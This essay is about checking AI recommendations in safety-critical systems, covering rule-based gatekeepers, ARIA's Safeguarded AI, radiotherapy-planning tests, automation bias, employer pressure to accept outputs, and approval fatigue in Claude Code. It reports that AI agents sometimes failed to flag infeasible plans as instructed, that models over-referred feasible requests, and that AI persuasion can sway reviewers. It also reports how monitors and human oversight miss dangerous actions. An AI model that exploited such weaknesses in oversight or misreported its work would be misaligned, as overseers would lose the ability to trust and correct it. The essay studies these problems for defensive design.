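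People, rather than physics, set many of the limits that proposals are checked against. Unlike stopping distances, these include who may issue a command and what has to happen first. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to combine a language model with written rules, including one called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". In the paper's demonstration, an agent has to tell an applicant which documents a master's programme requires. The rules allow it to look up the requirements and to finish, but not to send an admission offer. If it proposes an action it isn't permitted to take, the proposal is rejected with a reason and the agent tries again, for at most four steps. A proposal to finish completes the task only if the record shows that the agent looked up the requirements.

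There has been one demonstration run of this pattern, and no measurement isolates its effect. One hackathon project tested a variant in which a simulator checks each plan. It compared letting a rule engine choose the path with letting the model choose, running each option three times. The rate of simulated violations was 10.5% with the rule engine and 16.4% with the model.

Their evidence is stronger for a pattern that gives the rules more control. The rules determine each interview question, while the model phrases it and judges whether the person has answered it. This pattern reached the correct decision in all 770 test runs. A model applying the same rules by itself was right in only 31 of 60 conversations in 96-question interviews. Of the 50 errors it made in the 64- and 96-question tests, 45 were unsafe.

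GURU, a system that Grosvenor and colleagues built at their own company, has a rules engine that checks a proposed action and its predicted effect for wrong units, values out of range, missing preconditions and breaches of hard limits. Depending on how serious a violation is, the engine blocks the action, ranks it lower, refers it to a person or starts a fallback. In a planned reactor application, it would block any command to the reactor's control drums predicted to push the fuel temperature over its limit. Several parts of the reactor work are still research goals.

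One test measured how much the rules help in generating the computational grids that engineers use to simulate airflow around an aircraft. Across 312 aircraft surfaces, the grids captured 98% of the thin layer of air near the surface with the rules on and 85% with them off. This is good evidence that the rules improve the grids, but little evidence that they prevent accidents. The test also used an older grid generator than the current system does.

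Misra and colleagues' ADMITBench puts each proposed plant action through five pass-or-fail gates: whether the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the proposal addresses the relevant hazard, authority and procedure allow the action, and its physical consequences are acceptable. Failing any gate rules a proposal out, and only proposals that pass all five get a score. This prevents a plan's high efficiency from offsetting a small breach of a safety limit, which can easily happen when software adds everything into one total.

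The gates check the action separately from the diagnosis. A model may correctly recognise that a reactor has lost cooling but recommend an adjustment based on an unreliable flow meter, while a model that cannot identify the fault may sensibly recommend holding steady and calling someone. ADMITBench accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the planner lacks the authority to act. It tests advisers offline and does not control anything. Its first release covers a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues have not yet reported how any model performs on it.

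### Safeguarded AI's change of direction

Someone still has to show that the check itself is right. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to do this with mathematical proof. Dalrymple, who was directing the programme, explained the plan for a power grid in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025). Experts would turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. An AI would produce a control application and a proof that it stays within those bounds. Operators would deploy the application only after a separate proof-checker verified the proof, and would then monitor whether the real grid still matched the mathematical model.

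The plan has since changed considerably. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme was dropping its specialised machine-learning work because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. The programme also widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to tasks such as verifying software and hardware. The leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations.

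By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools, that applications would begin with cybersecurity, and that the programme would end in late 2027. The original thesis also included the hope of a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active and closed projects and an open call on cybersecurity.

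Physical control remains a later aim. The thesis describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour carries a certificate, which is essentially Simplex with proofs. It also suggests a way to find barrier functions for systems with thousands of variables, where nobody can write down a suitable *h* by hand. An AI could search for one, and a small trusted program could then check it, which takes far less computation than finding it. The result would be sound even if the AI were completely unreliable, provided that the checker and the model of the system were right. A demonstration on a power grid is unlikely soon if cybersecurity comes first.

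### A test on radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy plan has to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it, and sometimes no plan can do both. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) describes a test in which the right decision is known in advance. Some requests were impossible, and a good system should refer those to a person. Others were difficult but known to be feasible, because the researchers had a stored plan that met every goal.

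The most revealing task involved a target that overlapped the jawbone. Suppose the overlap contains 100 small cubes of tissue. The goals allow at most 30 cubes of the target to receive too little radiation and at most 50 cubes of the jaw to receive too much. Each shared cube must receive either too little for the target or too much for the jaw, but the goals allow only 80 such failures in total, so no plan can meet both. A program can detect this by adding the two limits and comparing the sum with the number of shared cubes.

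They compared four systems on 30 patients. The figures here are for Terra, the larger of the two language models they tested.

| System | What the language model decides | Correct decisions | Overlap conflicts referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning script | Nothing | 60.0% | None |
| Script with arithmetic checks | Nothing | 99.2% | 9 of 10 |
| Script after a language-model review | Whether planning should go ahead | 95.4% | 50% |
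| Full language-model agent | Every planning step | 92.1% | 25% |

Both systems with a language model recognised nearly every problem that the request stated outright. They did badly when they had to calculate the conflict, even though the case summary contained the necessary numbers. In all 15 of its misses, the full agent used up its three optimisation attempts, then submitted a plan that listed the unmet goals but did not describe the request as infeasible.

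The comparison favors the arithmetic checks, because the researchers wrote them for these conflicts. Nusrat and Thind present that system as an indication of what can be done when a conflict is known beforehand. A hospital would also meet conflicts that nobody had anticipated, which the language model might handle better than a fixed rule.

A correct decision also did not guarantee a good plan. All four systems correctly went ahead with the feasible requests, but 24% of the resulting plans missed a goal that the stored plan had met. More computing time did not help the script, because its choice of objectives caused the misses.

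SAGE, an agent that plans real treatments, met every goal in 35 of 39 logged runs. In the other four, one goal failed in all ten attempts. SAGE correctly named the failing goals in all 88 of its replies, but this achieved little because its instructions gave it no way to stop or ask for review. For one patient, SAGE was instructed to mark the case as not feasible if the goal still failed after four attempts. It never did, because the software showed it only the last three attempts and not the attempt number.

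### How a working check can approve a dangerous action

A software check guarantees that a system will stay in the safe set, provided that the system starts there, the rule covers the relevant danger, the measurements are accurate enough, the model matches the real system, and every command goes through the check. Any of these conditions can fail even when the check works exactly as designed.

The rule may be wrong or incomplete. The vehicle's rule covers the obstacle ahead but not a lorry close behind, so full braking could cause an accident. ADMITBench has the same weakness. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete procedures or incorrect safety constraints in a plant's profile can produce misleading verdicts. Adding rules does not always help. Dalrymple gives the example of an AI that wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high. If engineers then forbid shutdowns above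 a certain demand, they may also block an emergency shutdown that a real fault requires.

Bad measurements defeat the check more directly. Suppose the distance sensor reads 10 metres too long. The vehicle brakes fully when the reading is 40 metres, but the obstacle is 30 metres away, so the vehicle hits it at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Every calculation was correct for the measured distance. An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. Feng and colleagues describe how false signals can impair a laser scanner's detection of obstacles or corrupt a satellite position, which can lead to unsafe movements that higher-level checks do not detect.

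The model may also stop matching the world. Suppose rain halves the braking rate to 2.5 m/s². The real stopping distance is now 80 metres, but the shield still lets the vehicle hold its speed 50 metres from an obstacle and makes it brake only at 40. It hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). Dalrymple proposes monitoring whether the model still fits, but this helps only if it catches the mismatch early enough. In this example, a mismatch detected only once the vehicle brakes would be detected too late.

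Even a carefully tested physical model can be accurate for some cases and inaccurate for others. Grosvenor and colleagues compared their simulator of satellite manoeuvres with real ones, using the 607 of 1,626 recorded manoeuvres that had suitable tracking data. The simulator failed to match about 5% of manoeuvres with a single engine burn and about 33% of those with several. It supplies training data and does not approve manoeuvres, but a check built on it would deserve much more trust for single burns.

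Using a second language model as the check removes the need to write a formal rule, but it brings back the original problem. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an older study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and also judged the plans. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. In the earlier inequality, the chance of accepting a bad proposal was therefore 84% and the chance of rejecting a good one about 2%. Today's models plan far better, but the study shows how a decider can look lenient and harmless while stopping few bad plans.

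### What cautious checks cost

Engineers can protect against wet roads and faulty sensors by adding margin. On a dry road, the shield lets the vehicle hold its speed until the obstacle is 50 metres away. If engineers always assume a wet road, that distance becomes 90 metres, and if they also allow for a 10-metre sensor error, it becomes 100. On a dry day with an accurate sensor, the vehicle then has to slow down twice as far from the obstacle as it needs to. A software check reduces a system's capability mainly by refusing safe actions in this way.

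Power grid operators already pay for this kind of caution, even without AI. Dalrymple notes that they do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready and waste some renewable energy. Britain spends more than £3 billion a year balancing its grid. Caution accounts for only part of that, but no planner, however good, can save that part if its proposals are checked against the same safety margins.

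The mistakes a check makes depend partly on whether it has to prove a proposal safe or prove it faulty. Simplex, shields and barrier functions reject any action they cannot show to be safe. If the model is right, they let nothing dangerous through, but they also reject every safe action that falls outside the proof. The arithmetic check in OpenGray rejects only what it can prove impossible. It should never turn away a feasible request, but it misses every problem it has no proof for. For most physical dangers, engineers will prefer the stricter rule and have to accept that it blocks some safe actions.

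Treating everything outside the controller as an opponent is even more restrictive, and Tumova and Dimarogonas point out that it often makes it impossible to find any safe controller. If a car has to be safe against a pedestrian who may jump in front of it at any moment, it can hardly drive. The car can drive if we assume that people will not step out when it is close, but its safety then depends on that assumption. Tumova and Dimarogonas measure how limiting a set of advice is by the average number of moves it forbids over a long run in the worst case. This measure could also be used to compare two software checks. However, it only counts forbidden moves, and removing ten useless actions may hurt performance less than removing the single best one.

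In OpenGray, the arithmetic checks refused none of the 25 feasible requests. The smaller language model, Ministral 3 8B, wrongly referred 8 of 50 attempts at those requests to a person when it only reviewed them, and 7 of 50 when it did all the planning. These results don't cover the hardest cases, because the feasible requests mostly tightened the limit for the spinal cord. None was a barely achievable version of the jawbone conflict, where a cautious check would be most likely to make a mistake.

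Handschuh and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy in a test of telephone triage with simulated callers. A language model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs, but the model combined with rules was right in only 243. A single fault in the part that judged the callers' answers caused the combination's errors. After the researchers fixed it, the combination was right in 278 runs, about as good as the model alone. So some of the accuracy lost by adding rules comes from ordinary faults that engineers can find and fix, especially if the software records why it made each decision.

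Grosvenor and colleagues state that their design "gives up nothing in accuracy". They base this mainly on one task, judging the risk of collisions between objects in orbit, where their method scored highest of five, ahead of fully retrained language models. They add that the same approach carried over to detecting anomalies in reactors. But these results compare ways of estimating risk. A system could predict collisions very well and still refuse many safe manoeuvres, so measuring the check's effect would require running the same planner with and without it and counting the good actions it blocked.

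Checking can also improve the planner's results if the planner receives the reasons a plan was rejected. In the block-stacking study, GPT-4's first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems. When a conventional program checked each plan and returned the errors for revision, 88 ended with a valid plan. This works when there is time for another attempt, as in treatment planning and day-ahead grid planning, but the vehicle at 50 metres has only half a second.

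When time is short, better measurement can reduce the delay caused by a wide safety margin. A vehicle that senses how slippery the road is could start braking at 50 metres on dry days and at 90 metres on wet ones. But its safety then depends on the new sensor too, and a sensor that reports a dry road in the rain could cause the kind of crash that the wider margin used to prevent.

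## People who accept bad recommendations

An operator can notice dangers that no software check covers, but this helps only if the operator examines the recommendations and is willing to reject them.

### Bias, complacency and justified trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes a *commission error* by acting on a wrong recommendation, and an *omission error* by missing a problem the system did not flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the concept to Mosier and Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. In a grid control room, approving a switching action that overloads a second line would be a commission error. Overlooking an overload because no alarm sounded would be an omission error, which a planner can cause without recommending anything.

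According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency occurs when someone who is supposed to watch an automated system checks it too rarely and performs badly as a result. An operator who never opens the planner's power-flow results is complacent, while one who sees in them that a line would exceed its limit and approves the plan anyway shows automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explained both as problems of how people allocate their attention.

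If a planner is right 99 times in 100, an operator who accepts nearly all of its recommendations may be behaving sensibly. A high acceptance rate therefore does little by itself to distinguish justified trust from misplaced trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a better standard, which is whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

By that standard, people often do poorly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The study's figures imply that participants rejected about 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the correct ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Participants with the richest interface trusted the AI more than those with the plainest, but were no better at judging its advice. They accepted more of the correct recommendations (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected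 fewer of the wrong ones (35.4% against 43.8%).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Automation bias therefore varies a lot with the task and the person, rather than being a general tendency to trust machines too much.

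### How people come to check less

Checking a system that is usually right takes effort and usually achieves nothing. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study that varied the automation's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. It adds that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours anyway.

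The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people accept bad recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. The difference in effort is much larger for an operator who can accept a switching plan with one click but must search for an alternative by hand.

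Another mechanism is *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it. Researchers measure this for numerical judgements as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, an AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Rosbach and colleagues note that people give advice an average weight of about 0.3, though general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI gave it 0.54. A weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment,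 the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's earlier estimate, and more under time pressure. A grid operator can't average two switching plans this way, but a plan on the screen may still determine which part of the grid the operator thinks about.

Designers often add explanations so that people can catch the mistakes. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. With explanations added, it was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. An explanation helps people reject bad advice only if they can see the flaw in it.

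### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

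*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

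*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists in breast imaging, giving them some AI risk estimates that were intentionally wrong.

| Task | Participants | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Rating mammograms | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
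| Rating mammograms | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Diagnosing written cases | AI-trained physicians | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Choosing how to manage a breast-imaging case | Trainee radiologists | 84.0% | 67.3% |

The drop among the AI-trained physicians looks small partly because half of the advice given to the "bad" group was still good. If that group did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, it must have averaged about 62% on the three with errors.

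None of these comparisons measures how people would have done without advice. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also led experts to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

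Sceptics can fairly object that bad advice from people has a similar effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. Replacing the planner with a senior colleague might therefore not remove the problem, though a colleague could hardly make a recommendation every few minutes all day.

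Many experiments also test the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram experiment is an exception because it tested radiologists reading mammograms, but it was a simulation in which nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. An operator who saw errors that often in real work would presumably stop trusting the product.

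Experience helped in all of the imaging studies. The more advanced trainees performed about equally well with good and bad estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Loss of skill is therefore a serious worry. Bainbridge's argument, described earlier, was mainly about operators who have to take over by hand, but operators need the same skill to judge a planner's recommendation. The people who approve switching plans today learned by working out such plans themselves, and their successors may not learn that way. These experiments can't show how soon that would matter, because they compare novices with experts but don't follow experts who use AI for years.

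### When one recommendation in a thousand is wrong

Experiments need the planner to make frequent errors to produce results. A planner good enough for a control room would make far fewer, which makes it harder for the operator to catch them.

Suppose one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, and an operator reviews 20 recommendations a shift for 200 shifts a year. About four of the year's 4,000 recommendations will be wrong, or one every 50 shifts. The chance of encountering no errors in 1,000 recommendations is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Approving everything would be correct until the first error, and a new operator would have to review about 3,000 recommendations, which takes 150 shifts, to have a 95% chance of encountering one.

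If a planner makes only four wrong recommendations in a year, managers learn little about how reliably an operator catches them. An operator who misses 30% of wrong recommendations on average still has a 24% chance of catching all four.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, so those seven were visible enough to detect. The two settings differed in more than rarity, as Evans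 and colleagues acknowledge, but lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation because the radiologists did worse when they believed real patients were involved.

Laboratory results show the same pattern. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of half.

The mammogram figures allow a rough illustration, although finding a tumour in an image differs from finding a flaw in a switching plan, and none of these tests used targets as rare as one in a thousand. Suppose a planner improves from one error in 100 to one in 1,000, and its reviewer's miss rate rises from 12% to 30% as a result. The number of bad actions that get through falls from 1.2 to 0.3 per thousand recommendations, a fourfold improvement compared with tenfold for the planner alone. Even a reviewer who had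 stopped catching anything would let through only 1.0 per thousand, slightly fewer than before. The rarity problem is therefore no reason to prefer a worse planner, but the operator's catch rate should not be assumed to stay the same after every upgrade.

Adding reviewers does not always reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students did worse than one student. Voting cancels errors only if people make different ones, and rarity biases everyone towards the same answer.

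*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

### What AI persuasion adds

A planner that explains itself in words can also argue for its recommendation. AI models are now very good at arguing, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) showed in four experiments with 6,923 people. The expert persuaders included debating champions and professional canvassers. The people being persuaded were online survey participants, and most conversations were about British policy. Elite debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more.

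The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

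This finding applies only partly to technical advice. An operator can check a recommendation in a few minutes by running a power-flow calculation, but people can rarely check an answer to a policy question that quickly. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), and a grid operator knows far more about grids than most survey participants know about policy. The models had instructions to persuade. A planner normally would not, but training on operators' approvals could reward the same behaviour.

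The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points in a follow-up months later. That decline does not help an operator who has to decide within 11 minutes.

The finding about volume is probably the most useful for designers. At 240 words a minute, reading a 294-word argument for each of five suggestions would take about six minutes, more than half the time available in the overloaded-line example. A short justification that gives the affected lines and the margin left on each would leave more time for checking. It would also remove the volume of text that seems to have given the AI its advantage.

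### Remedies and their side effects

Defenders of human review can reply that better design and training can fix these problems. Several trials have tested such changes.

People could record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people who searched mammograms before seeing the computer's markings missed fewer cancers than people who saw the markings from the start, with no increase in false alarms. Letting people choose whether to use the markings worked less well, since few did.

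A trial with 70 American doctors was less favourable to recording a judgement first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared doctors who saw an AI's diagnosis before giving their own with doctors who gave theirs first. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first did 8.9 percentage points better than those who gave their own first. But this AI was usually right, so being anchored to it would mostly help. Recording a judgement first is supposed to protect doctors against AI errors, and the trial did not plant any.

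The study also found an unexpected side effect of having the doctor go first, because the AI could read the doctor's answer before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the doctor-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first ones. The AI was now anchoring on the doctor instead of the reverse, so its agreement would have meant very little. A designer can prevent this by hiding the person's answer until the AI has committed to its own.

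Showing uncertainty has more direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. It used the same design of six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light also fails if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

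A system can also withhold a recommendation when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the overall harm from bad advice but led them to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). These are omission errors again, and they may occur because people take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong.

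Planting errors makes errors less rare for the people checking. Airports already do this with software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Scattering 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary trials improved detection of the real ones, as did putting a block of extra trials with feedback in the middle. The students then took longer to decide that no T was there, 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76.

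But when there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared among the planted trials. Operators trained on planted overloads may therefore get better at spotting overloads but not other planner errors. Other results are also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

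Planting errors would also give people many more recommendations to review. To raise the share of wrong recommendations from one in 1,000 to one in ten, a company would have to plant about 110 errors for every 1,000 real recommendations. At one in ten, the students in the white-blood-cell experiment still missed half of the targets. The radiologists missed only 12% at a share of 50%, but reaching that share would take nearly 1,000 planted errors for every 1,000 real recommendations, nearly doubling the number to review.

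Epping and colleagues found a way to make planted cases more useful. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Giving people feedback on a set of known cells that was half cancerous reduced misses but raised false alarms. The researchers also asked some people for a probability instead of a yes or no, averaged nine answers for each image, and used the known cells to correct the average. In one example, the group rated some images roughly 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous, but about 75% of them were. After correction, the group missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy ones. A control room can't ask nine operators about an overloaded line, but a utility could use this method for day-ahead plans.

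*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader framework for human oversight. To monitor an AI, a person must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person must be able to act, and an intervention that addresses the risk must be available. The group tried its template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared formal responsibility in a way that could leave each relying on the other. They report no measurements of whether using the framework prevents harm, so for now it is mainly useful for finding gaps.

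Its most useful idea for rare errors is to separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which people look for patterns across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. An operator who gets four wrong recommendations a year has too few to see a pattern, but a company with 50 such operators would have about 200 a year to study, if someone later finds out which recommendations were wrong.

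## How a recommendation becomes an order in practice

An operator who can see that a recommendation is wrong may still accept it because refusing is too burdensome. An employer can cause this without changing any rules. Under the manual, the operator still makes the final decision, but the paperwork, targets, workload and staffing leave little practical choice except to accept. The recommendation has then become a *de facto mandate*, an output that people are formally allowed to refuse but have to follow in practice.

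The cases with the best data come from job centres, a health insurer and software development, and none of them involves a safety-critical control system. Military targeting is far more dangerous, but most of the evidence about it comes from anonymous officials.

### Refusals that need a written defence

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program was at first supposed to advise staff, who would make the final decision. It placed roughly a third of unemployed people in the third profile, which excluded them from most support programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

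The program scored the answers to 24 questions, eight of which it filled in from existing records. A counsellor could accept the resulting profile with no extra work, but had to type a justification to change it. An on-screen warning reminded counsellors that the system recorded every change and that the ministry could inspect it. Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

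The counsellors knew they could change a profile, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once. This is consistent with the 0.58% figure, because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two people.

The safety argument depends on the decider having the time and authority to refuse. The counsellors formally had that authority, but using it took effort and attracted scrutiny, whereas accepting a wrong profile did neither. They also had little time, with interviews averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask.

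Recording the reasons for refusals is still sensible. Without them, a grid company can't repair its planner or notice an operator who rejects good suggestions out of habit. The trouble comes from asking for reasons only when operators refuse. The company could also ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances, and let operators explain urgent refusals after the emergency.

### Targets tied to the planner's output

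A target for agreeing with the planner can make staff follow its recommendations without managers penalising individual refusals. Patients and families suing UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, say it set such a target for nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The program compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million other patients in a database.

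The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the 1% figure comes from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which cited internal documents.

If the allegation is true, the target left reviewers very little room for judgement. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the company instead applied the target to the average of 100 such patients, a reviewer could add 20 days in total, enough to give ten patients two more days each. An eleventh patient with an equally good case could stay longer only if someone else left earlier than projected.

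Requiring a reviewer's answer to be within 1% of the planner's takes away the reviewer's authority to refuse the recommendation. It also invalidates the assumption that the reviewer's errors are independent of the planner's, because even a reviewer who knows the patient well will repeat the planner's mistakes almost exactly.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. It has described the tool as merely a guide, and it told the court that the plaintiffs' request for the names of nH Predict's developers rested on the "faulty premise" that the program makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota deferred that question in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The surviving claims are contract claims, based on the insurer's documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents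 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend this kind of care, which could show whether a target existed and what happened to people who missed it. The case had not reached trial by September 2026, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to disclose their experts.

The March order also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using nH Predict in 2019. That fits the allegation, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase came from a target, the predictions themselves, or a general decision to spend less.

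### More approvals than anyone can read

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode it asks for permission first, so a user may face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

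Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

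Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with the automated check by default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. The decline during sessions is harder to explain away, since those conditions applied throughout. (It may still overstate the effect of fatigue, if the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 prompts.)

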